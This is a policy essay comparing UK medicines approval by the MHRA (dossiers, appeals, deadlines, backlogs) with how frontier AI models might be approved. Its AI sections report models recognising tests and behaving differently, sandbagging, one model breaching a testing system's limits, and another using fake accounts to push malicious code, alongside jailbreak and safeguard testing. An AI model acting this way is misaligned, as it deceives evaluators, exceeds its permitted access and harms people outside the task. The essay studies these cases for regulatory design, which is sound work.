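Pfizer designed and ran this trial and analysed the results, although an independent board monitored safety. This arrangement is normal. The MHRA does not repeat companies' trials, so it needs other ways to check whether it can trust the results.

An applicant must give the MHRA the data on which its application relies. The dossier follows an international format, with separate modules for manufacturing, laboratory and animal studies, and human trials. The company must submit full trial reports, not just the published articles, and disclose unfavourable results and abandoned studies. Withholding relevant information is an offence.

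Inspectors can also visit the places where the evidence came from. At a hospital that took part in a trial, they can compare the company's data with patients' medical records and check that participants gave consent. They check laboratories against Good Laboratory Practice standards, and factories against Good Manufacturing Practice, which includes cleanliness, record-keeping and the testing of ingredients.

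Manufacturing matters because a trial result applies only to the product tested. Pfizer and BioNTech added factories and made larger batches as they developed their vaccine, so the MHRA compared later batches with those from the trial. A government laboratory, the National Institute for Biological Standards and Control, also had to test every batch before anyone could use it.

Specialist assessors examine the different parts of the dossier. According to MHRA's *National assessment procedure for medicines*, they send the company a single list of questions, which may include "major objections", problems that would prevent approval unless the company resolved them. MHRA normally has 210 days to decide, not counting the time the company takes to prepare its answers.

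If major objections remain, the MHRA consults the Commission on Human Medicines. Ministers appoint the commission's members, and *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012* require at least eight. The commission can set up specialist groups to help, but where the law requires the MHRA to consult the commission, the commission itself must give the advice. For the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, an expert working group advised the commission on five dates between September and November 2020, and the manufacturer answered questions about production at a separate meeting.

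The MHRA publishes a report on each new medicine it authorises, with commercially confidential material removed. It also publishes a report on each refusal once any appeal is over, unless the company withdraws its application before the final decision. Williams, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Life Sciences 2026*, note that the agency releases very little about pending applications.

### How a company can contest a refusal

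If the commission thinks it may be unable to recommend approval, it writes to the company with its reasons. The company has 28 days to say whether it wants to respond in writing or at a hearing, and normally six more months to make its case. The MHRA can skip this step only if the company has failed to answer its questions in time.

After a refusal, the company has another 28 days to ask for a review. It loses this right if it made no case to the commission and the MHRA followed the commission's advice. The Review Panel that considers borderline products also handles these reviews, according to terms of reference from the MHRA (2026). *Review upon oral representations*, a schedule to the regulations, bars civil servants from the panel, and anyone who has served on the commission or its expert groups in the previous year. The hearing is public if the company wants.

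The reviewers may consider only what the MHRA had when it made its decision and any newer evidence against the product, so a company with new data in its favour has to make a new application. The reviewers normally report within 60 days of the hearing, but the MHRA again makes the final decision.

The company's last resort is the High Court, or the Court of Session in Scotland. Under *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012*, it has three months to argue that the authority exceeded its powers or failed to follow the regulations. The court can quash the decision on those grounds, but it cannot grant the licence, even if it finds the company's science more convincing. Only someone whom the authority notified of the decision, normally the company, can use this route, so patients who believe that the MHRA approved a dangerous drug cannot.

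### Four conditions that make the method work

The vaccine trial was convincing partly because it was large, but its size would not have helped with a different kind of product or disease. Anyone applying the same method to something else, such as an AI model, needs to know what the method depends on.

An applicant must prove that the product is stable, because evidence from one batch is useful only if the next batch is the same. Consistency is easy to achieve for a simple chemical in a tablet but harder for vaccines and other biological medicines, where a small change in production can alter the product. This is why vaccines need independent batch testing. Even if the product stays the same, an accurate measurement of its efficacy can go out of date when its target changes. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, and new variants of the coronavirus partly escaped the immunity that the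 original vaccine gave.

An applicant must state the medicine's **indication**, the use it is meant for. Researchers use the indication to decide whom to study, and the regulator uses it to decide which benefit to weigh against the risks. The MHRA first authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for people aged 16 and over, and extended it to 12-year-olds in June 2021. British doctors can now prescribe even thalidomide for a cancer of the bone marrow, under strict rules to prevent pregnancy. Doctors weaken this requirement when they prescribe a medicine for a use outside its licence, because the MHRA has not weighed the benefits and risks of that use.

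**A trial needs a measurable outcome and a comparison group.** COVID-19 was common in 2020 and a laboratory test could confirm it, so investigators had 170 cases to compare within a few months. A drug meant to slow dementia might need years of observation, and a very rare disease may have too few patients to form two groups. Doctors cannot give a placebo to someone with a life-threatening infection, so trials of new antibiotics often aim to show only that the drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. Rare side effects are also hard to test this way because, even when the outcome is easy to recognise, a trial has too few people for a comparison to mean much.

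The harms an applicant must assess fall mostly on the people who take the medicine. Investigators can count these harms because they know who the trial participants are and can keep examining them. The participants have also agreed to take the risk, and later patients can discuss it with their doctors. Effects on other people are much harder to detect. For example, the main vaccine trial did not establish whether vaccinated people could still catch the virus without symptoms, which would affect whether they might pass it on.

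Antibiotic resistance is the clearest exception among harms. A patient may take an antibiotic and recover without side effects, while the treatment helps resistant bacteria spread to people who never took the drug. The MHRA can take this into account because Regulation 58 refers to risks to "the public" as well as to patients. But a trial that follows a few hundred patients for several weeks cannot measure this harm, because most of the people affected are outside the trial and may not fall ill for years. Their number also depends on how widely doctors prescribe the drug after approval. Laboratory tests can show how readily bacteria develop resistance, but much of the protection comes from controlling how the drugs are used. Patients generally need a prescription for antibiotics, and the NHS keeps some of the most valuable ones in reserve.

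## What evidence could support approval of a model's capabilities

Four conditions made the Pfizer-BioNTech trial convincing: a stable product, a stated use, a measurable outcome with a comparison group, and risks that fall mostly on the user. A frontier model does not fully meet any of them, but its developer would still have plenty of material for a dossier, some of which already exists.

Developers publish a long document called a system card with most major releases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, works through the card for two Anthropic models. It covers biological threats, cyberattacks, safeguards and prompt injection, in which an outsider hijacks an AI agent by planting instructions in something it reads. One section is about capability tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The headings look a bit like the modules of a medicines dossier, but the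 company chooses what goes under them.

### Testing what a model can do

A capability evaluation uses a safe task to stand in for a dangerous one. In cybersecurity, testers often hide a piece of data in a simulated computer network and ask the model to retrieve it. They give the model suitable tools, run the exercise many times and record how often it succeeds. In biology, they may ask questions that only an experienced laboratory scientist could answer. A more expensive method is a randomised controlled trial in which novices plan an experiment, some with the model and some with only a search engine. Comparing their plans measures what the model adds to what people could already do.

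UK AISI had used such methods on more than 30 systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It found that models far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of chemistry and biology, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025).

Testers often switch off a model's safeguards before evaluating its capabilities. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this as standard for cyber evaluations. It makes sense for learning what a thief could do with a stolen copy, but ordinary customers would get the model with its safeguards on.

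An authority would need the transcripts (the step-by-step records of each test run) as well as the scores, for the same reason that the MHRA asks for full trial reports. A low score may only mean that the testers used poor tools or gave up early, and a high score can mislead because models sometimes cheat. UK AISI describes a cyber test that staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems, which set off a security alert.

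### Why a dangerous skill is not yet a harm

Finding a flaw in a hospital's software is the first step in both attacking and repairing it. AISI found rapid improvement in both offensive and defensive cyber tasks, and the British government has already used frontier AI to find weaknesses in its own software. Unlike liver damage from a drug, which is bad for every patient, a high score at finding flaws is evidence of both a benefit and a risk. An assessor cannot tell from the score alone which is larger.

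For one type of attack, the expected harm is roughly:

Expected harm ≈ number of attackers × chance of getting past the safeguards × extra chance of success with the model's help × damage per successful attack

Safeguard tests help to estimate the second term, and capability evaluations help to estimate the third. The developer knows much less about the other two. The number of attackers depends on criminals and foreign governments, and the damage depends on whether the hospital has backups and how quickly it repairs known flaws. An authority could approve a model in March and find by June that the risk had doubled because a criminal gang had started attacking hospitals, even though nobody had changed the model.

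*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, which opposes approval modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), objects to requiring developers to prove a model safe before release. That is a fair objection to a demand for absolute safety, but medicines regulators weigh benefits against risks. The main difficulty is deciding which benefits to count when a model has no indication (the specific use for which a medicine is approved).

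AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation* argues that policymakers have concentrated on AI's harms and paid too little attention to whether AI works. It calls for developers to explain what problem a system addresses and what benefit it provides. This is practical for a security tool, because testers can count the flaws it finds that engineers then fix. It is harder for a general-purpose model, because the list of possible benefits seems open-ended and a developer's version of that list would probably be promotional.

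### Safeguard tests

Testers check safeguards by attacking the version of the model that customers would receive. They might present a forbidden request as fiction, put it in code or split it into harmless-looking pieces. They most want to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round the model's safety rules.

AISI's testers bypassed the safeguards of every system in their December 2025 report, but the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

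Hours of expert effort are a sensible unit for measuring how well a model's safeguards resist jailbreaks. Testing laboratories rate safes similarly, by how many minutes a skilled person with tools needs to open one. Unlike breaking into a single safe, however, posting a universal jailbreak online saves the next attacker all the work. An authority would therefore also want to know how quickly the developer detects and blocks new jailbreaks.

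### How much a clean record proves

A developer might hope to show that a failure is very unlikely by running many tests without one. The rule of three, a simple statistical formula, gives an approximate 95% upper limit on the failure rate after such a run.

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

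(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If none of the roughly 19,000 vaccinated people in the Pfizer-BioNTech safety analysis had suffered a particular side effect, the true rate could still have been as high as one in 6,300.

To show with 95% confidence that a model fails no more than once in a million trials, a developer needs about 3 million trials without a failure. If it stops at 300,000, it can only claim a rate of no more than one in 100,000. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million trials. If a computer can mark the answers and each trial costs a penny, 3 million trials cost £30,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer. But if a specialist needs five minutes to judge each answer, the marking takes 250,000 hours, or roughly 150 years of full-time work.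 Even a failure rate of one in a million may not be good enough, because a model that handled 100 million requests a day would still fail about 100 times a day.

The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Testing a model on 3 million rewordings of the same 200 requests provides an amount of evidence closer to that of 200 trials than of 3 million.

Attackers violate these assumptions because they do not pick their requests at random. They read the refusal, change the wording and try again. Even an attacker who learned nothing from refusals and had a one in 1,000 chance on each attempt would be more than 99% likely to succeed within 5,000 attempts. Attackers can also reuse whatever works. A strange string of text that random testing would not find in a billion tries may succeed almost every time for someone who knows it.

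The rule of three is useful for bounding the rate of accidents, such as an agent deleting a customer's files during routine work. A developer should not use it to claim that only one attack in a million will succeed.

### Models that recognise a test

A frontier model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, which a vaccine in a trial cannot do.

This matters most for tests of how a model tends to behave, rather than what it can do. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four models as research assistants in a simulated AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. Finding no sabotage attempts is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way in a real company.

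UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports findings from the institute's pre-release testing. In 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

Anthropic read Mythos 5.2's internal activity during the company's own automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company offered little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. A regulator with the MHRA's powers could have requested that estimate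 and paused its assessment until the company provided it.

In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

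In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran simulated versions of the exercise. Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were part of the simulation, and this belief may have made its behaviour worse. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

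Bad behaviour in a test should count heavily against an application, while good behaviour should count only a little in its favour. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they recognised the test. If two organisations with that much access can't agree, an assessor reading a dossier is unlikely to settle the question.

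Capability scores are somewhat safer, since a model cannot fake a skill it lacks. But it could hide a skill it has by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' written reasoning. AISI's December findings suggest this kind of monitoring is becoming less dependable.

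More realistic tests would provide better evidence. UK AISI made its testing environment realistic enough that models could not reliably distinguish records of real use from similar tasks rerun by the institute. When asked, however, the models could still identify the alignment tests from the tasks themselves. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research digest, reports that replaying real conversations measures misbehaviour more accurately. But ordinary conversations rarely give a model the chance to do something catastrophic.

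The same digest reports that models trained on text about how evaluations work go on to score as safer, a problem that medicines regulators do not have. The MHRA publishes its assessments, but if an AI authority published its tests in detail, the next applicant's model might be trained on them. The authority would probably have to keep some tests secret, which would make it harder for a developer to challenge a refusal based on them.

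### Safety cases

An authority would still have to turn all these results into a decision. In several dangerous industries, the operator has to start that process by writing a safety case. The operator makes a claim about safety, breaks it down into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, and the regulator looks for gaps. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people.

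An AI developer might claim that offering a model through a filtered online service will not materially increase successful cyberattacks on British hospitals. The simplest argument is that the model cannot carry out or assist such attacks even with its safeguards off. The main evidence would be capability evaluations and proof that the testers had tried hard to make the model succeed.

Once a model has a dangerous skill, the developer can no longer rely on the model's inability and must argue that attackers cannot use the skill. This takes much more evidence: how long the safeguards hold, how quickly staff spot and ban attackers, and how well the company protects the model's parameters, or weights, from theft. If the model works as an agent, the developer must also argue that it will not cause harm unprompted. That argument would rely on behaviour tests, which models can often recognise.

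A safety case requires the developer to write down its assumptions so that an assessor can challenge them, but preparing one can become a formality. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined the work on it. An AI authority could guard against this by having some of its staff write the strongest possible case for refusing approval.

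### Carpenter and Ezell's doubts

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, set out the reasons to doubt that medicines-style approval would suit frontier AI. They define approval regulation as one where a regulator makes a firm run tests and uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. In their account, the testing requirement and the veto strengthen each other. Drug companies are also always developing new products, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator.

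Carpenter and Ezell then explain why this is possible for drugs. A drug is an identifiable molecule from an identifiable company, and there are few enough companies for regulators to watch. Scientists know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how common they are from large samples. Regulators can see that a trial is happening. Selling a new drug in secret is hard, partly because American insurers pay only for recognised products, and doctors provide another check.

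Frontier AI fits the drug approval process poorly, partly because the product can keep changing. Anyone with access to a model's weights can train it further, and others can connect it to new tools, so it is unclear when a model becomes a new product or how far evidence about one version applies to another. A thief could also use an unreleased model, whereas a failed drug does little harm in storage. The company that deploys a model often did not build it, and may lack the expertise and inside information to test it properly.

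Measurement is harder still, because people can describe some AI harms but cannot put a probability on them, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compared attacking a model to find its flaws with the stress tests banks underwent before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell also warned, two years before AISI's 96% figure, that training might teach models to behave well in tests and differently in use.

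Enforcement is their other main worry. A small laboratory might develop a model without telling anyone, or a company might move to a country with weaker rules, and the harm could still cross borders. Even the FDA struggles to make companies finish the further studies they commit to. Five years after it approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and no similar workforce existed to examine AI developers.

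Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval and think lighter rules could help prepare for it. Registration would show who was developing what, incident reports could build a list of measurable harms, and researchers could standardise their evaluations. Large training runs need so much computing power that regulators might detect them through data centres, and high costs may keep the number of developers manageable. Regulators could approve what deployers do, in addition to or instead of what developers do.

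Drug regulation grew in stages. The American law of 1906 let officials act only against drugs already on sale. Review before sale became a requirement in the 1930s, and proof of effectiveness in 1962. European countries, which had been more lenient, later moved towards American standards. Carpenter and Ezell admit, however, that learning by experience works badly if one of the first experiences is a catastrophe.

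In *Flying blind into the AI age*, Osborne and Barez (2026) call better measurement tools an urgent need. By the end of 2026, their argument about measurement looked stronger than their argument about visibility. The leading developers are well known and let outsiders test many of their models, but nobody has a good way to estimate how often a model that recognises tests will misbehave outside them.

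Approval does not necessarily have to wait for mature tests. The AI Now Institute points out that the FDA created and organised much of the expertise it now relies on, because companies had to do research to satisfy it. Developers of AI might likewise pay for mature tests only when a regulator demands them. *Certified Safe* (2024), which draws on Carpenter and Ezell, still urges governments to consider approval for frontier AI, but recommends several preparatory measures first.

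### Whether to approve the model or its applications

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) is more favourable, partly because it compares AI mainly with software in the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices, which is closer to a frontier model than a pill is. It concludes from a literature review and interviews with 20 experts that general-purpose models are at least as complex as these devices, more novel, and potentially just as dangerous.

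The institute recommends requiring approval before a model goes on the market, because a fault in the model can spread to every product other companies build on it. High-risk applications would need a second approval. Developers would bear the burden of proof, outside auditors would check their work, and regulators would get advance notice of large training runs. The institute acknowledges that the FDA mostly judges products in narrow uses, that compliance costs could favour big companies, and that a regulator might depend too much on industry's expertise. It also calls for substantial funding, citing the Civil Aviation Authority's £140m revenue and staff of over 1,000 as a British comparison. AISI's budget is little more than half that revenue.

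In a memo that came out of a meeting of experts who did not always agree, AI Now says it thinks FDA methods suit applications best. A hiring tool or a diagnostic program has a stated purpose that it can be tested against. Identifying every possible harm from the underlying model in advance may be intractable, and AI Now suggests that financial regulators' approach to systemic risk may be a better guide there. In its longer study of the FDA, it warns that approval could turn into "check-box certification" and give companies a chance to capture the regulator. Yet it considers approval before sale potentially the most powerful point to intervene, because that is when the company most needs something from the regulator.

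Whether to assess a model or a particular use of it depends on the harm. If a bank wants to use AI to decide who gets a loan, a financial regulator can examine that use and would learn little from approval of the underlying model. Criminals will not apply for approval, so to address their misuse the authority has to act on the model or the terms of access to it, even though the evidence there is weaker.

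### Inspectors and embedded evaluators

Any authority that relied on developers' tests would need to check that the developers ran them as described. MHRA inspectors have legal powers to enter premises and examine records without the company's consent. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that the FDA can likewise inspect drug companies' data, processes and systems at will.

In autumn 2026, AI companies voluntarily began to let outsiders in. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

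Such evaluators may see things that a visiting inspector would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on a company's controls as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs. MHRA inspectors also check a company's controls, such as a factory's cleaning records, but usually on a short visit.

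OpenAI's arrangement is narrower than Anthropic's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside the company for four months, with limits on what they may see. They will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but agrees that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise.

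Even under the more generous arrangement, the company keeps a good deal of control over what the public learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and whether they affected important findings.

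The MHRA also removes commercial secrets from its published reports, but its assessors see the full evidence first and can refuse the licence. METR cannot block a release, so its influence comes largely from what it can tell other people, and redactions weaken it much more than they would a regulator.

AI evaluation also differs from drug regulation in how it is funded. Anthropic accepts that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announces that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1bn over five years, acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they report. Drug companies pay fees to the MHRA, and AI Now warns that fees can make a regulator beholden to industry. But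 a drug company that dislikes the result cannot choose a different British regulator, whereas an AI developer can decline to renew a pilot with an evaluator.

The two arrangements could work together. Embedded evaluators could observe the company from inside on an authority's behalf, provided the law gave them access and let them pass unredacted findings to the officials making the decision.

### Approving a deployment

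Much of the evidence discussed so far concerns a model in a particular setting. The same weights can be fairly safe behind filters and dangerous without them. This is also a reason to license a deployment, meaning the model together with its safeguards and access terms.

A developer might apply to release the same model in three forms, each requiring different evidence. For a public chatbot, it would report what the model can do without safeguards, how long experts take to bypass the safeguards, and how quickly staff respond when the safeguards fail. For a version with fewer filters, sold only to security companies, jailbreaks would matter less, and most of the evidence would concern how the developer checks its customers and whether those customers can prevent the model's theft. For an open-weight release, the authority should disregard nearly all the safeguards, since users can remove them,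 and assess whether the model would be acceptable for anyone to use without safeguards.

The authority could then approve the first two and refuse the third, which it could not do if it had to give a single verdict on the model.

Every application would have to cover security, because theft of the model's weights would turn a restricted deployment into something like an open-weight release. An application should therefore fail if the developer's security is poor, even if its filters are excellent.

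Thousands of businesses build products on the leading models, and no authority could assess each product. It would have to approve standard sets of terms that the developer imposes on its business customers, and require separate approval for unusual or high-risk uses. Carpenter and Ezell's concern about deployers also applies here, because a small firm that adds its own tools to a model may change the risk without being able to test the result. The simplest answer is to make the developer limit what customers may add and show that it can detect when they exceed those limits.

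An authority approving a deployment would still not know how many attackers there were, or how a model that recognises tests would behave outside them. It would have to make a judgement, as the MHRA does, but with much weaker evidence than a vaccine trial provides. It could therefore reasonably start by approving access for a small group of users with limited tools, and require the developer to apply again before offering more.

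## Assessment deadlines, paused clocks and backlogs

A developer that had to apply again each time it widened access to a model would care a great deal about how long each application took. Medicines law gives the MHRA 210 days to decide on a marketing authorisation, and the agency can finish in 150 for innovative medicines. Companies usually wait much longer than this, because the MHRA does not count days when the clock is paused.

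### From submission to decision

The MHRA has separate timetables for innovative and established medicines. Innovative medicines include anything with an active substance new to the UK, and all vaccines and other biological products. Established medicines are mostly generics, copies of drugs whose patents have expired.

A company with an innovative medicine should notify the MHRA at least three months before it applies. It must then apply by one of the monthly deadlines, which the agency sets to fit the meetings of the Commission on Human Medicines (CHM). Staff first validate the application by checking that the file is complete. The assessment clock starts three weeks after the deadline, or on the next monthly start date if validation takes too long.

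Assessors then have 90 days to read the dossier and send their first questions. The clock then stops until the company replies. The company has six months to answer everything. If it doesn't, the MHRA tells the company that it proposes to refuse the application, although the agency can allow more time in exceptional cases.

Once the clock restarts, the assessors have 60 days, until day 150, to study the answers. If they are satisfied, only final compliance checks remain. If they still have minor questions, they send a second list, stop the clock again and give the company three months to reply. They can send a third list on the same terms. Any major objection still open at day 150 goes to the CHM instead. The MHRA aims to decide by day 210.

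### Why day 150 can arrive after a year

MHRA's *Submission and assessment timetables for innovative medicines applications* (2026) gives fixed dates. If a company submitted an application on 9 January 2026, the application would reach day 150 on very different dates depending on how quickly the company answered the first questions.

| | Reply in 5 weeks | Reply in 3 months | Reply in nearly 6 months |
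|---|---|---|---|
| Company submits | 9 January | 9 January | 9 January |
| Clock starts | 30 January | 30 January | 30 January |
| First questions, clock stops (day 90) | 30 April | 30 April | 30 April |
| Deadline for the reply | 5 June | 31 July | 23 October |
| Clock restarts | 8 June | 3 August | 26 October |
| Day 150 | 6 August | 1 October | 24 December |
| Calendar days since submission | 209 | 265 | 349 |

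If the slowest company then received a second list of questions on 24 December and took the full three months to answer, day 210 would fall in late May 2027, and the MHRA would have met its deadline more than 16 months after submission.

The company takes up most of the extra time, which it may need for new laboratory work. The monthly deadlines add some too. A company that finished its answers on 6 June, one day late, would wait until 6 July for the clock to restart.

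Performance figures depend on whether they count the days when the clock is paused. MHRA (2023) used "elapsed days" for the whole time from validation to decision, including pauses. Taylor reported in *Euro Roundup* (2023) that the median for national applications was more than 200 elapsed days in the year to May 2023, although the agency had offered a 150-day assessment since the end of 2020. An application could take 200 elapsed days and still meet a 150-day target, because the target excludes pauses.

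### What the law requires

Regulation 58 of *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012* requires the licensing authority to "take all reasonable steps" to decide within 210 days. The regulation sets no penalty for a late decision and does not treat a missed deadline as approval. If the authority has not decided by day 210, the application stays open and the company still may not sell the medicine. In principle the company could ask a court to order the authority to decide, but that order would not require it to grant a licence.

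The MHRA also counts the 210 days slightly differently from the law. Under regulation 58, the count begins the day after a company submits a compliant application, and a pause ends when the company provides what the authority asked for. The MHRA starts and restarts its clock on fixed dates. Read literally, the regulation does not clearly allow the MHRA to leave out the three weeks before the January start date in the example, or the month lost by the company that replied on 6 June.

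### The backlog of 2023 and 2024

At the end of 2023, the MHRA was missing its time limit by months, mainly for established medicines. Decisions by the national route took an average of 496 days in December 2023 and 333 in January 2024, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *MHRA approvals miss targets by more than 100 days, data show* (2024). On 4 January, 1,167 product licences were overdue. The British Generic Manufacturers Association complained that some licences were taking two years or more, when they should typically take 12 months.

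The agency had expected some of this. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the MHRA's previous plan aimed to assess only 50% of medicines within the statutory limit of 210 days, and that its 2023 plan raised the target to 80%, then to 90% the following year.

Before Brexit, the MHRA earned fees by assessing medicines for the EU's regulatory network. Pink Sheet's *UK Regulator To Lose 20% Of Staff In Post-Brexit Cost-Cutting Plans* reported that the loss of this income was one reason for a plan to cut about 300 of the agency's 1,200 roles. Unions and regulatory experts warned that the cuts might delay approvals or reduce the agency to rubber-stamping EU decisions, according to Pharmafile's *Future of MHRA uncertain amid Brexit-fuelled shake up*. In the MHRA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2023–2024* (2024), the chief executive, June Raine, admitted that approval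 times for established medicines had fallen short. She listed wider pressures on the agency, including leaving the European system, replacing resources after the pandemic, and responding to the Cumberlege report, a 2020 review of how the health system had failed patients harmed by medicines and pelvic mesh.

It is hard to say how much of the backlog the job cuts caused. The agency reported 1,416 staff for 2023–24, more than the workforce of 1,200 it had planned to shrink. But that total includes laboratory scientists and inspectors, and does not show how many experienced assessors had left.

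The MHRA cleared the backlog partly by tightening the rules for applicants. From March 2024 it refused incomplete applications at the outset. Under MHRA's *Established medicines marketing authorisation application process changes* (2024), companies got one round of questions and at most 60 days to answer. The MHRA took applications in order of validation date, except where a product could meet a public health need, such as by preventing a shortage. It also added resources.

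The MHRA's average approval times were long even as its backlog shrank. In October 2024, established medicines took an average of 560 counted days, and only 5% of the 141 granted were on time, according to MHRA (2024). New active substances averaged 298 days, with one of four on time. Yet by 4 November the number of overdue licences had fallen to 362. A monthly average covers only the applications decided that month, so it rises when staff decide the oldest ones. An agency could keep its average low by deciding new applications and leaving old ones waiting, so the number overdue is the better measure of a backlog.

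The Pharmaceutical Journal's *MHRA eliminates backlog of medicines awaiting marketing authorisation* reported that the MHRA announced on 13 December 2024 that it had dealt with all 1,167 applications in its backlog, though it was still working through others that had become overdue since January. MHRA's *Business plan* for 2025–26 states that the agency was again meeting its deadlines for applications received from 1 September 2024.

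Performance has been much better since. In September 2026 the agency decided every national application within 210 counted days, with a median of 200 for established medicines and 86 for new active substances (MHRA, 2026). The median for new active substances varies a lot, presumably because there are so few in any month. MHRA's *Quarter 1 2026-27* (2026) gives it as 162 for April to June. The median for established medicines that quarter was 196, and the slowest application took exactly 210 counted days, which suggests that the limit largely determines when staff finish.

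According to Pharmacy Business, an industry survey found that 90% of national applications now get approval within 12 calendar months and the rest within 15. In *MHRA performance*, Medicines UK, the trade body behind the survey, argues for cutting the time limit for generics to 100 days and notes that the current limit has not changed for decades.

### Fees and staff

The MHRA gets about 80% of its income from statutory fees, and a company currently pays £124,194 for a major national application. In August 2026 the agency proposed raising that to £157,366 from April 2027, partly to pay for more assessors and better computer systems. It also proposed up to ten priority places a year for new active substances, for which applicants would pay an extra £100,000 each and get a decision in 180 calendar days (MHRA, 2026).

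Under the same proposals, the MHRA would guarantee its first assessment of a new active substance within 90 days and pay a rebate if it was late. The rebate would cover only the part of the fee increase linked to better performance. For a major application, that is about £22,000, the difference between the proposed fee of £157,366 and the £135,285 the company would pay after an ordinary inflation-type rise. This is very little compared with several months of lost sales, and the MHRA's own research found that companies care more about predictable timing than compensation. Still, the agency would for the first time lose money under its fee rules for being late on these applications.

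MHRA's *Board Meeting Held in Public* (2026) records 1,602.8 full-time-equivalent staff at the end of May 2026, 161 vacancies, and budgeted running costs of £234m for the year. These staff also regulate medical devices and blood products and run a large laboratory. The board papers describe rising numbers of licence applications as a pressure on capacity, and the agency was adding assessor posts in response. This pressure should be taken seriously because the backlog is recent.

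### A frontier model on the same timetable

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, 70 days later. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March and GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 49 days later. At those rates, Anthropic would release two successors during a 150-day review and a third on day 210. OpenAI would release three in 150 days and four in 210.

Those sums don't include any time when the clock is paused. If Anthropic had submitted Opus 4.6 on its release date and taken three months to answer questions, as in the middle column of the table, the review would have reached day 150 in late October. By then the testing firm Artificial Analysis was publishing results for Opus 5.5.

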